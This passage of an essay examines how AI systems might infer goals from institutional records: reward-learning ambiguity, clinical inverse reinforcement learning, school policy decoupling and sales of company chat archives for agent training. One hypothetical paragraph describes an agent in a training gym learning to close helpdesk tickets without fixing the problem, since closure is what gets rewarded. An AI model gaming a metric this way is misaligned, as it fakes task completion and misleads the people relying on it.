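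No pair that explains the policy can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs is just that shortest program with a few extra lines, so all three are close to the minimum length. But a system that pursued the second reward function would copy the ward, whereas one that pursued the third would do anything except what the ward does.

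A preference for simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. The true account may be that staff try to help their patients and sometimes give in to pressure. If the sign of the reward function is reversed, and the planner reverses it back before acting, the new pair describes staff who try to harm their patients and nearly always fail. It predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only two minus signs longer.

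Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how far each bias distorts each decision. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are biased.

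This part of the argument can be disputed, because a complex explanation may still be the shortest one available if human behaviour comes from a messy combination of goals and pressures. The argument might also prove too much, because one could write a degenerate theory of physics whose only law is that everything happens as it did, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. But even if the sensible pair were shortest, the degenerate pairs would remain close competitors and the reversed pair would remain a near tie. The comparison with physics also fails when a developer uses the result. A physicist predicts events from the laws and the starting conditions together, so how the theory divides them matters little. A developer keeps the reward function and discards the planner, so a wrong division changes what the system does even if the two together predicted what the ward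 did perfectly.

The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could otherwise design a language in which the correct answer is the shortest program, though they would already have to know the answer to do so.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, premises about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must already share such premises. Noisy rationality and zero pressure on quiet days are both normative assumptions. A weaker one, that nurses and doctors don't want to send sick patients away, would rule out only the first row of the discharge table.

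### Removing treatment that departs from the consensus

Developers who train on medical records usually hope to improve on current practice. Riachi and colleagues warn that treating the records as examples of optimal behaviour undermines that goal. Training only on patients who did well is a poor remedy, because it may leave few severe cases to learn from. Bovenzi and colleagues tried to identify bad decisions by comparing clinicians with their peers. They used records from a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, covering 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

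They first inferred a reward function from all the patients. For each decision, they calculated how much expected reward the clinician had given up compared with the best action under that function, and they averaged these losses over the patient's stay. They then removed the half of the stays with the largest average losses and inferred a second reward function from the rest. They reasoned that a stay with some known poor decisions is more likely to contain others. Judging decisions by expected reward also avoids blaming clinicians for having sicker patients.

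Pruning changed the results somewhat. Among patients with low blood pressure, the 25 lowest-ranked states looked more dangerous after pruning, with the average level of an enzyme that signals liver damage rising from about 400 to 813 units per litre. In the sepsis data, the average heart rate in the 25 best-ranked states fell from 91 to 86 beats a minute. But patients in those states were breathing almost pure oxygen both before and after pruning, which is not a sign of good health.

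The study also lacks outside evidence that the removed decisions were worse. In both groups of patients, the removed stays were no more likely than the others to end in death. Bovenzi and colleagues reasonably reply that death is a crude measure of care. They also report that badly ranked stays tended to end in low-reward states, but the reward came from the same method that ranked the stays.

The approach is more convincing when most staff meet a standard and some don't. For patients with low blood pressure, switching to the consensus treatment would have raised the inferred reward more for Black patients than white patients, and more for single patients than married ones. The researchers think this may be a sign of unequal care. If they are right, the hospital already met the standard for some patients, and a learner could infer it from how they were treated.

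Pruning backfires when the staff share the compromise. On the imaginary full ward, the first round infers a preference for early discharge, so the procedure treats keeping a patient as a mistake. If there are 100 patients and pruning removes five of the ten whom the ward kept, the inferred preference rises from 2.20 to ln(90 ÷ 5) = 2.89 units. If pruning removes all ten, the estimate grows without limit. At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, the procedure would have discarded the records of the quarter of schedulers who entered the date the patient asked for. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a clear consensus about what is best, and that an inaccurate first round could remove relevant data.

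*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that can work even if nobody in the data behaves well. Someone states how far each observed person falls short of the best possible behaviour, and the method keeps only the reward functions consistent with all of these statements. This suits a shared compromise better than pruning does. But the developer has to know in advance how far the ward falls short, which is much of what they wanted to learn.

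### Learning goals from discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor also writes a discharge summary describing the illness, treatment and recovery. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to learn a reward function from 25,370 intensive-care stays in the same Boston database.

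A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. Patients who died received 1 if the death was sudden and possibly avoidable, and 2 if the decline was long or inevitable. Survivors received 3 for severe lasting damage, 4 for a partial recovery and 5 for a good recovery. The model also rated how much each summary revealed about the treatment of sepsis, so that vague summaries would count for less.

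The researchers then paired stays with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better stay a higher total reward. The network assigns a reward to every four-hour step, based on the patient's condition and the doses of fluids and vasopressors. As in noisy rationality, the probability that stay A beats stay B is exp(total reward of A) ÷ (exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B)). This approach does not require the doctors to have treated patients well, because a badly managed stay is useful as the worse half of a pair.

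Three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). Compared with a reward based only on survival, the learned reward correlated more closely with the number of days patients spent alive without organ support (0.48 against 0.38) and slightly less closely with death (−0.57 against −0.64). When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients, these correlations fell to nearly zero.

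Tan and colleagues also trained a treatment policy on the reward. Patients whose actual doses were closer to the policy's recommendations tended to recover better, and the pattern was weaker but still present among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. This is only modest support for the policy, because doctors give higher doses to patients who are deteriorating. Since the policy favours light treatment, a larger gap between its recommendations and the actual doses may partly reflect how ill the patient was. The researchers adjusted for severity at the outset, but they do not claim that following the policy would cause better recoveries.

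It is less clear whose goal the system learned. The researchers defined the five scores in the model's instructions and included detailed guidance on dialysis and hospice care. The three clinicians used the same definitions, so their agreement shows that the model applied the scale much as doctors would, but not that an intensive-care unit would have chosen this scale. A unit might regard a peaceful death that respected the patient's wishes as good care, but such a death could score no higher than 2 on this scale.

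In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the scale is a normative assumption. Writing it in plain language, rather than hiding it in an algorithm, lets the unit's staff read it and object. The summaries bring another risk. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward may inherit biases in how doctors document their work.

The study would not settle the question of early discharge either, because discharge is not among the actions and the researchers kept only the last intensive-care stay of each hospital admission. If a patient left the unit too soon and had to return, the treatment data would leave out the earlier stay.

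### Comparing quiet days with busy ones

If a ward behaves differently on quiet days, comparing them with busy days is one possible way around the theorem. Collecting data in different conditions has some theoretical support. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous even with unlimited feedback. The review of inverse reinforcement learning cites a proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments if the training environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes.

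These results assume the learner already has a suitable model of how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains, because an unknown planner may distort behaviour differently in each environment. In the discharge example, the developer can infer *d* from quiet days only by knowing the pressure on those days. If a target for free beds still adds 1 unit of pressure to discharge patients, *d* is 2.39 instead of 1.39. If the hospital earns money for every day a patient stays, the pressure may instead favour keeping patients. If that pressure were 1.39, *d* would be zero, and the ward would be keeping patients on quiet days purely for the income. The data still determine the change in pressure between quiet and full days, which is 3.58 in each case, as long as *d* is the same on both.

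Real intensive-care units change their behaviour when they fill up. Graff, in *When ICUs get busy, doctors triage patients more efficiently, Penn study finds*, describes an analysis of more than 200,000 patients in 155 US units between 2001 and 2008. At the busiest times, patients left an estimated 6.3 hours sooner than they otherwise would have, but were no more likely to die in hospital and no less likely to go home eventually. Graff presents this as evidence that busy units cut hours of little value. If so, practice is distorted on quiet days rather than busy ones, because staff keep patients longer than necessary when beds are free.

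Others see the early discharges as the problem. *The implications of intensive care unit capacity strain* notes that patients discharged at times of high strain had slightly higher odds of returning to intensive care. *Delphi study to derive expert consensus on a set of criteria* states that crowding can cause premature discharges, which leave unstable patients on wards with a lower level of care. A developer who sets the pressure on quiet days to zero adopts this second view, probably without noticing. Crowding can also change which decision is right. If a bed goes to someone who needs it more, early discharge may serve the unit's ideal, in which case part of what the example calls pressure belongs in the reward function.

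Preventing blood clots is a clearer case. The review of capacity strain cites a study in which patients became less likely to receive appropriate preventive treatment as admissions and patient numbers rose. A patient's need for this treatment hardly depends on how many other beds are full, so it is reasonable to blame the strain for the decline. But the judgment that the treatment is appropriate still comes from medicine, not from the pattern of behaviour.

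Neither Bovenzi's group nor Tan's could have compared treatment on quiet and busy days, because their data described each patient's condition but not how full the unit was. A learner trained on that data would average over both kinds of day and infer the clinicians' goals from the average.

### Telling the learner about the distortion

If developers know how people go wrong, they can build that knowledge into the planner. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested whether a system could learn the biases from data. Learning the planner sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the system needed an approximate planner that a neural network could learn, and the approximation worsened the inferences more than learning the biases improved them. The paper concludes that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some knowledge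 of human biases alongside the data.

*More Than Irrational* (2025) shows that a little prior knowledge can help a learner interpret flawed behavior. Its simulated agents act on false beliefs because their memories are limited. The learner knows that memory is the problem and accurately infers how limited it is by watching the agents act. On the ward, the equivalent would be to know that pressure starts when only a few beds are left and grows as each one fills. The developer could then estimate the strength of that pressure from the records.

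Knowing the direction of a bias also changes which cases deserve attention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that methods for training language models on human judgments shouldn't discount every judgment made in a situation that invites bias, because some people avoid the bias. It instead adjusts the assumed level of rationality for each response. On the full ward, this would mean giving more weight to the 10% of patients whom staff kept despite the pressure. Consensus pruning would remove those patients from the data.

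Psychologists have catalogued many biases of individuals, but a ward's distortions come largely from its budget, staffing and targets, so someone who knows the hospital would have to list them. Some current research omits this step. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring how much weight agents give to different values, which assumes that agents act primarily on their values. The paper tests the method in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a city. Applied to a crowded ward, the method would attribute the effects of the bed shortage to the staff's values.

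### Looking beyond the choices themselves

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions can help distinguish between goals that would lead to the same action. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that he holds the better hand. Calling fits both goals, even though they are opposites in this situation. An observer who could follow her reasoning would know which goal she had.

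The observer must also know what each step of the reasoning means, which is difficult when the reasoning happens in a human brain. Institutions do some of their reasoning in the open, in handover meetings and messages about who should leave the unit. But words can also mislead, since a doctor who needs the bed may write that a patient is ready to leave when the patient is not.

Staff can also tell researchers which decisions they regard as failures. An international survey, *The current state of intensive care unit discharge practices*, asked about premature discharges. Of the 83 participants who answered, 57% had not observed any. Lack of capacity was among the top three reasons given for premature discharges. Staff who call a discharge premature are applying a standard that the unit did not meet, and a list of discharge times would not show that standard.

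The invented example already depends on such a standard, because a learner cannot tell that 90% of patients left early without knowing when they should have left. The Delphi study asked European experts to agree on criteria for when a patient is ready to move to a general ward. A developer could use these criteria to label the discharges in a hospital's records, although an individual unit might not accept the criteria.

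Answering questions is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to staff's answers too. Staff may say what sounds respectable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Treating the answers as roughly sincere is therefore another normative assumption. It is easier to test than the assumption that staff are under no pressure on quiet days, because a researcher can reword the question, ask different staff, and check whether staff object when a colleague breaks the norm they described.

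## Schools: classrooms kept apart from official policy

Unlike an intensive-care unit, which records almost everything its staff do to a patient, a school records who taught which class and when but little of what happened in the lesson. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, whose general theory of decoupling grew partly out of research on schools, tried to explain this in *The Structure of Educational Organizations* (1978). They argued that US schools tightly control credentials and timetables but hardly control teaching.

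### What schools check and what they take on trust

*Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems* (Labaree, 2023) quotes Meyer and Rowan's definition of education, which requires a certified teacher, a standard topic, a registered student and an accredited school. Schools check these things carefully because colleges and employers accept a diploma without asking what its holder learned. A district would soon hear about an uncertified third-grade teacher, however well she taught, but might not find out for years that a certified one taught fractions badly.

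Meyer and Rowan drew on surveys of superintendents, principals and teachers around San Francisco. Only one of 30 superintendents said the district office evaluated teachers directly. Among principals, 85% said they did not work with their teachers daily. Two-thirds of the teachers said colleagues watched them teach once a month or less, and half said the same of their principal.

The other half of the teachers had a principal who visited more often, which is more inspection than the theory suggests. The surveys asked about supervision, but lessons can be much alike without it if teachers share the same training and textbooks. An earlier conference paper, *Notes on the Structure of Educational Organizations* (1975), accepts this and argues that whatever coordination exists comes from outside the school's own structure.

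Organisations of many kinds avoid inspection for fear of what it might expose. According to the same paper, schools also avoid it because no method of instruction has agreed effects, which makes it hard to set a standard to inspect against. Schools rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan had called "a logic of confidence and good faith". The principal assumes that the teacher is teaching, and the district assumes that the principal is running a school. To protect these assumptions, people stay out of each other's classrooms, avoid awkward questions and overlook what they happen to see.

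The emergency-department charts contained many false entries about the doctors' main work. If Meyer and Rowan are right, a school's files would be mostly accurate but contain little about teaching, which is its main work. A system trained on them could learn to staff and schedule a school without learning anything about how to teach a child to read.

Later researchers thought the theory was too sweeping. Spillane and Burch argue in *Policy, Administration, and Instructional Practice* that scholars treat instruction as a single thing and so conclude too easily that policy doesn't affect it. For example, a district might decide which textbook a teacher uses but have no influence on how she handles a wrong answer.

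### Reading policy in three classrooms

California changed its policy on teaching reading twice in little more than a decade. In 1987 the state adopted a framework that favoured children's literature over drills in letters and sounds. By the late 1990s it required phonics, the explicit teaching of how letters represent sounds. Cynthia Coburn studied how these changes reached the classroom in *Beyond Decoupling* (2004). She followed three teachers in two elementary schools, using interviews and classroom observation. She traced the messages about reading that reached them between 1983 and 1999 through policies, textbooks, training and colleagues.

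If classrooms were decoupled from official policy, teachers would have ignored most of these messages or complied only on paper. Coburn found five kinds of response. The last column of the table is an inference about what a lesson plan would show for each kind.

| Response | What the teacher does | What her lesson plan would probably show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection | Dismisses the message | The old approach |
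| Symbolic response (decoupling) | Changes the appearance of her work but not the teaching | The new approach |
| Parallel structures | Runs the old and new approaches side by side | Both approaches |
| Assimilation | Reads the message as a version of what she already does | The new approach |
| Accommodation | Rethinks her assumptions and changes how she teaches | The new approach |

Assimilation was the most common response. Teachers were more likely to take up a message that fitted their existing beliefs, and they found it harder to ignore one that was specific and came from several sources. So policy reached these classrooms, but the teachers often changed its meaning. Three teachers are too few to show how common each response is elsewhere, and some of the evidence depends on their memories of the 1980s.

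A model trained on lesson plans could not tell three of the five responses apart. A teacher who complies for show, one who mistakenly thinks she is complying and one who has changed her teaching might all write "phonics, 9:00 to 9:30", and only the first would know that her plan was misleading.

Some of the missing information passes between teachers in conversation. Coburn and Woulfin (2012), in *Reading Coaches and the Relationship Between Policy and Practice*, studied coaches who helped teachers carry out Reading First, a federal reading programme. The coaches taught new methods and pressed teachers to use them, but they also advised teachers which parts of the policy to focus on and which to ignore. This advice would be useful to a value learner because it comes from someone who knows both the policy and the classroom, but few schools would write it down.

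### Departing from policy to protect good teaching

California's reversal shows why one cannot treat official policy as the ideal. A teacher who drilled letter sounds was departing from the state's framework in 1990 but following it in 1999. The state's goal was still to teach children to read, and only its view of how to do so had changed. A model that treated the 1990 framework as the standard would have marked her down for a practice the state later required.

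Trusting the teachers would be equally rash. Some who resisted phonics in the late 1990s also believed they were protecting their pupils, in their case from dull drills that would put them off books. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, an expert group requested by Congress, reviewed the experiments and found that systematic phonics helped young children learn to read. Those teachers may have held the right ideal but been wrong about the means, in which case copying what they did would serve that ideal badly.

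The conflict continued when California schools adopted reading programmes that told teachers in detail what to do. *When Highly Qualified Teachers Use Prescriptive Curriculum* (Maniates, 2010) describes a tension between following such a programme faithfully and adapting it to local conditions. A teacher might skip a scripted page because she sees that her class already understands it, or because she is running late. If the school's records showed the skipped page at all, they would look the same in both cases.

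To tell these cases apart, an AI system needs the teacher's reasons and some evidence of how the pupils fared. For instance, she might skip pages only after the whole class has passed a quiz. That pattern would support the charitable reading, but it would appear in the records only if both the quizzes and the lessons were dated.

### A principal who enforced the policy

In the 1990s US states and districts began to judge schools by their results, usually on standardised tests, which put the 1978 account in doubt. Brian Rowan, who wrote the 1978 chapter with John Meyer, acknowledged this in *The New Institutionalism in Education* (2006). He and Heinz-Dieter Meyer wrote that the older view of schools "now seems oddly out of step with current events in the field". They pointed to demands for accountability that had tied practice more tightly to policy in organisations once famous for keeping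 the two apart.

Tim Hallett spent two years, from 1999 to 2001, observing and interviewing at an urban elementary school he calls Costen, and reported his findings in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The teachers were used to running their classrooms as they liked. A new principal, whom he calls Mrs. Kox, took the district's language of accountability literally and began to monitor their work. Hallett calls this recoupling, the process by which a policy that once existed only on paper comes to govern practice.

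The teachers described what followed as "turmoil". Hallett argues that they had lost not only their independence but also the certainty they had under the old arrangement about what a good day's work was and what they could expect from the principal. They came to see accountability as an attack and organised against Kox.

The teachers' reaction is evidence that their old routine had its own standards. Teachers who had been neglecting their work might also have resented a monitor, but they would have had less reason to feel confused about what good work was. Still, resentment and conviction are hard to separate, and Hallett studied how teachers understood the change, not whether their pupils learned more because of it.

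The conflict at Costen also produced explanations of teaching that a value learner could use. Teachers have little reason to explain how they teach until a principal interferes and they start to defend their methods. The most informative messages in a school's archive may therefore come from the months after someone began to enforce a rule. These messages will also be the angriest, and a learner that took them at face value would adopt one side's view of the dispute.

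Other administrators negotiate more with teachers. *Negotiating Policy Meanings in School Administrative Practice* examines formal school meetings in which leaders defended an outside accountability policy, worked out its meaning with teachers and tried to secure their cooperation. Minutes of such meetings would show how a policy came to have a local meaning that isn't in its published text.

### Lessons staged for the observer

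More inspection ought to fill the gap in the records. Maryland now sends teams into schools to observe lessons, interview the principal and hold focus groups with teachers, parents and students (Robelen, 2025). Each visit ends in a published report with ratings and recommendations. Such reports would give a model descriptions of teaching that schools in the 1970s hardly ever produced.

But teachers can change their lessons when they are observed. Duncan and Everitt (2022), in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, studied how principals carry out state-required teacher evaluations. To reduce teachers' stress, principals often let them put on a "dog and pony show", and sometimes helped. The teacher gave a lesson that followed the district's policy while the principal watched, but taught differently on ordinary days.

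The principal's evaluation form may describe such a lesson accurately, which makes it more misleading than a false chart. A model would be wrong to assume that the form described normal teaching, and a second observer in the room would not catch the error. The residents in the emergency departments also knew that someone was watching them, but they did not know which behaviour the researchers were checking, whereas teachers usually know the evaluation criteria in advance.

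The staged lesson does show that the teacher can teach in the approved way, at least once and with time to prepare. If she doesn't do so on other days, the cause is more likely the effort it takes, or her opinion of the method, than a lack of skill. Maryland's focus groups might reveal which, since pupils know whether the lesson was typical.

### A policy adopted for show that became real

Kox imposed a policy on a staff who rejected it. András Tilcsik describes a slower process in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a case study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had adopted a policy of dividing its budget by an objective formula. Its senior officials, who had begun their careers under communism, disliked the policy. They kept allocating money by their own judgment while telling outsiders they used the formula.

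To maintain the pretence that the formula determined the budget, the agency needed people who could run the calculations, so it hired younger staff with the right training. These recruits believed in the formula. As they rose through the agency and the older officials left, the formula began to determine the budget in practice.

This makes it harder to say what the agency's ideal was. An observer in the early years would have called the formula an empty gesture and taken the officials' discretion as the best evidence of what they valued. Ten years later, the same document described both the routine and the convictions of the people in charge. An accurate model of the early agency would have been a poor guide to the later one, because the agency's members had changed and the new ones wanted something else.

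Hallett's and Tilcsik's findings each come from one organisation, so they show that recoupling can happen in these ways, but not how often. The signs of recoupling also differ. At Costen, a developer would look for a new principal and a rise in complaints, whereas in the agency the change would have shown up first in the personnel files.

### What a model would learn from a school's files

Timetables are probably the most accurate records a school keeps, because classes could not meet without them. They show how much time each subject gets and which teachers are assigned to which pupils. If the most experienced teachers always take the top sets, an AI system might infer that the school cares most about its strongest pupils. But the pattern might equally arise because seniority lets those teachers choose their classes.

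A model would learn the vocabulary of the current policy from lesson plans, especially where teachers must submit them to the principal. The plans are more useful when compared with material not written for inspectors, such as worksheets and marked homework. A plan might list a discussion, while the worksheet from the same morning contains 40 sums.

Attendance registers affect school funding. California, for example, funds districts partly by average daily attendance, so a district loses income when a pupil is absent. Staff may make the same phone call to an absent child's family because they want the child to learn or because they want the funding. An AI system that inferred goals from a school's efforts might instead conclude from these calls that the school values attendance for its own sake.

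Test scores can distort a school's conduct even when nobody falsifies them. Jennifer Booher-Jennings's *Below the Bubble* (2005) examines a Texas elementary school whose rating depended on how many pupils passed the state test. Teachers sorted children into those who would pass anyway, those who might pass with help and those they considered hopeless, and gave most of the extra help to the middle group. An AI system that applied inverse reinforcement learning to the tutoring records would infer that the school placed the highest value on children just below the pass mark, a view of children's worth that nobody at the school would have defended.

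In Atlanta, Georgia, the scores themselves were false. After the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported gains on the state's 2009 tests that looked too large to be real, the state had the answer sheets scanned to count how often someone had erased a wrong answer and marked the right one. Analysts flagged a classroom if its count was more than three standard deviations above the state average for that grade and subject. If the counts followed a bell curve, chance alone would put about one classroom in 740 above that line. At some Atlanta schools, they flagged most classrooms.

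Erasure marks don't show who changed the answers, so the governor's special investigators, led by Michael Bowers and Robert Wilson, interviewed staff. In 2011 they reported that they had found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 teachers and principals, of whom 82 confessed. Some teachers had corrected answer sheets together at a colleague's house over a weekend. The investigators blamed unreasonable targets and a culture of fear, much as at the Phoenix veterans' hospital.

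The method worked because the erasures left a trace that a database of final scores would not contain, and because the analysts used the whole state for comparison. If they had compared Atlanta's suspect schools only with one another, many of the altered sheets would have looked ordinary. Some of Atlanta's gains were real. Its pupils also improved over those years on a national test that outside staff administer, so a developer who threw out every Atlanta record would lose evidence of some real progress.

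### Comparing records from before and after a change

Recoupling offers a developer a natural experiment. If the files are dated, the developer can compare what a school did before, during and after the enforcement of a policy. This is similar to comparing wards under high and low pressure, but it can also show whether a practice continues after the pressure ends.

The standard method, difference in differences, compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a similar group that the policy did not affect. In an invented example, a state asks for 60 minutes of phonics a day. A new principal at one school enforces the rule for three years and then leaves, while a similar school nearby never enforces it.

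| Minutes of phonics a day | Before | During enforcement | After the principal leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School with enforcement | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| School without enforcement | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Phonics time rose by 35 minutes in the first school and by 5 in the second, so the estimated effect of enforcement is 35 − 5 = 30 minutes. After the principal left, the first school was 10 minutes above its starting point and the second was still 5 above, so the estimated effect fell to 10 − 5 = 5 minutes. Teachers therefore dropped 25 of the 30 extra minutes once enforcement ended. The calculation assumes that the two schools would have changed in the same way without the new principal. A developer can partly check this by comparing how phonics time changed in the two schools in earlier years.

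The result separates what teachers did because of the principal from what they did anyway, but it does not identify the ideal. The teachers may have dropped the 25 minutes because they thought the time was wasted, or because the principal had arranged for classroom assistants who left when she did. They may have kept the other 5 minutes out of conviction or habit.

Stronger evidence would be a practice that teachers made sacrifices to keep up during enforcement. If they moved story time into their lunch break when the new schedule squeezed it out, they probably cared about it. An old routine may return after enforcement ends because it is convenient, but that doesn't easily explain why teachers would do unpaid work to preserve it. But teachers who defy a principal have good reason to leave no record of it.

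When staff turn over, the developer also has to distinguish officials changing their minds from officials being replaced. Suppose an agency like Tilcsik's has ten officials who each make the same number of decisions. Veterans follow the formula 10% of the time and recruits 90%. At first there are eight veterans and two recruits, so the agency follows the formula in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of decisions. Later there are two veterans and eight recruits, so it does so in 74%. Compliance has risen by 48 percentage points, although no official has changed how often they follow the formula.

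Demographers have a standard way to split such a change. For each group, they multiply the change in its behaviour by its average share of the staff, and the change in its share by its average behaviour:

change in the average = sum of (average share × change in behaviour) + sum of (average behaviour × change in share)

In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 10% × (−0.6) + 90% × 0.6 = 48 points, so turnover accounts for the whole rise. The first sum would probably be larger at a school like Costen, where a new principal took over mostly the same teachers.

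A learner that ignored the dates would combine the two periods and find that the agency followed the formula half the time. Under noisy rationality, it would infer that the agency is indifferent between the formula and discretion, when in fact the veterans strongly prefer discretion and the recruits just as strongly prefer the formula. Splitting the data by person and date would reveal the disagreement, but the developer would still have to decide whose preference the system should adopt.

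These comparisons require records that meant the same thing throughout, but recoupling often changes the records along with the conduct. When a principal starts to check lesson plans, teachers start to write them for her. The phonics time in the plans could jump from 20 minutes to 55 on the day she arrives, even if the lessons stay the same. A developer therefore needs at least one measure that the new policy gives nobody a reason to alter. In Atlanta, suspicious erasures fell sharply in 2010, when the state put monitors in the schools. For reading lessons, as long as principals don't start inspecting them, dated photocopier logs or the wear on a set of storybooks might work.

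## Firms: published values, employee reviews and internal messages

Little of a teacher's work reaches a school's files because most of it is spoken, but office staff do much of their work in emails, chat messages and task trackers, which preserve what people wrote to each other and when. Some companies now sell these archives to AI developers, whose models could learn from them how a firm works day to day.

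### The trade in company archives

Anna Tong reported in Forbes in April 2026 that when the captioning company cielo24 closed, its chief executive sold 13 years of emails, task tickets and workplace chat messages from Slack for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data* reproduces part of the article. SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork for startups that are shutting down, helped with the sale. SimpleClosure had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year. Most were apparently smaller, since Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* gives payouts of $10,000 to $100,000 per company. By October its sales platform had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and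 expected around $15,000 for its documents and messages.

Companies that are still in business get offers too. The AI data company Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the internal records of Warmly, a startup that builds AI agents, eight days after Warmly announced its sale to a larger firm. Warmly's founder refused, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). Brokers have pitched one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million to other companies, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), but these pitches may not have led to sales.

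The largest sale so far came from Spirit Airlines, a US carrier that stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the bankruptcy auction with a $10 million bid, beating Mercor's $7.5 million. Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, reports that the deal included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Google therefore paid less than two cents per message, even if the whole price was for the messages.

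Developers want archives mainly to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some build reinforcement-learning gyms, simulated workplaces where an agent practises tasks and is scored. An archive can supply a complete task for such a gym. In an example from 财联社, a ticket records that an employee cannot log in to a website, engineers discuss the cause in chat, an email contains the solution, and the code history shows what they changed.

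Someone still has to decide what earns an agent a high score. Suppose a training gym counts a helpdesk ticket as solved if the original staff marked it closed, and those staff had a target for closing tickets quickly. The agent will then learn to close tickets whether or not the problem is fixed. No company has published a test comparing real archives with other training data, so it is also unclear how much agents gain from the archives.

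In *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*, Landymore asks whether a failed company is a good model for succeeding in business. A startup may fail for reasons unrelated to how its staff worked, such as a rival with more money. But the archives on sale over-represent firms in trouble, and those firms' last months will be full of layoffs and desperate cost-cutting. An AI system that treats those months as normal mistakes behavior under strain for ordinary practice, as it would if it studied only full hospital wards.

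Privacy protections also change what a model can learn. Before the judge approved the sale of Spirit's data in November, Google agreed to exclude employees' medical data, drug-test results, and safety and disciplinary records (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*). The flight attendants' union had good reason to insist on this, but safety and disciplinary files record when employees broke rules, and penalties are some of the best evidence of which rules an airline takes seriously. Some traces of this evidence may remain in the messages. According to an objection quoted by Gizmodo, even data without names could show which crew bases raised grievances and what staff said about management.

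Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*, notes that the terms of the sale also require the removal of names to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that records about the same person stay linked after a code replaces the name. A developer could then follow one employee through several years of messages and tell whether views changed because people changed their minds or because the staff changed. The links also make it easier to work out who the employee was, although Google has promised not to try. Lawmakers in Washington state want to prohibit sales of workers' data even with names removed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

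### Values statements compared with employee reviews

A developer without access to a firm's internal messages can still read the values on its website. To test how much such lists reveal, Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull compared large companies' published values with more than 1.2 million anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor (*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020).

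The researchers first measured how strongly each company emphasised a value by dividing 1 by the number of values it listed. The broker Charles Schwab listed innovation as one of four values, so innovation got a weight of 25%. Quicken Loans listed it as one of 19, so it got about 5%. Any value a company didn't list got zero. They then ranked each company against others in its industry.

Software searched the employee reviews for comments on nine common values: agility, collaboration, customer orientation, diversity, execution, innovation, integrity, performance and respect. A company's score on each value was the share of comments about it that were positive. For example, a company scored 50% on integrity if half the reviewers who discussed its integrity praised it.

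Of the 531 companies with review scores, 444 had also published their values. For all nine values, the correlation between a value's prominence on a company's website and the company's review score for it was very weak. The correlations for collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity were negative.

Sull, Turconi and Sull conclude that there is no correlation, which is a little too strong. In a note, they report that the results for agility and innovation would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time, and the result for respect less than 5%. With 444 companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.12 to pass the 1% threshold, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 1.5% of the variation. So stated emphasis may carry a little information about how employees rate a firm's agility and innovation, but too little to help a value learner.

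### Who writes the reviews, and what they measure

Reviewers choose whether to write, and a large number of reviews does not correct for this self-selection. In *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies* (2019), Sull, Sull and Chamberlain report that the average company had 2,182 reviews, equal to about 4% of its workforce. They compare this favourably with political polls, which question a far smaller share of voters, but good pollsters select people at random.

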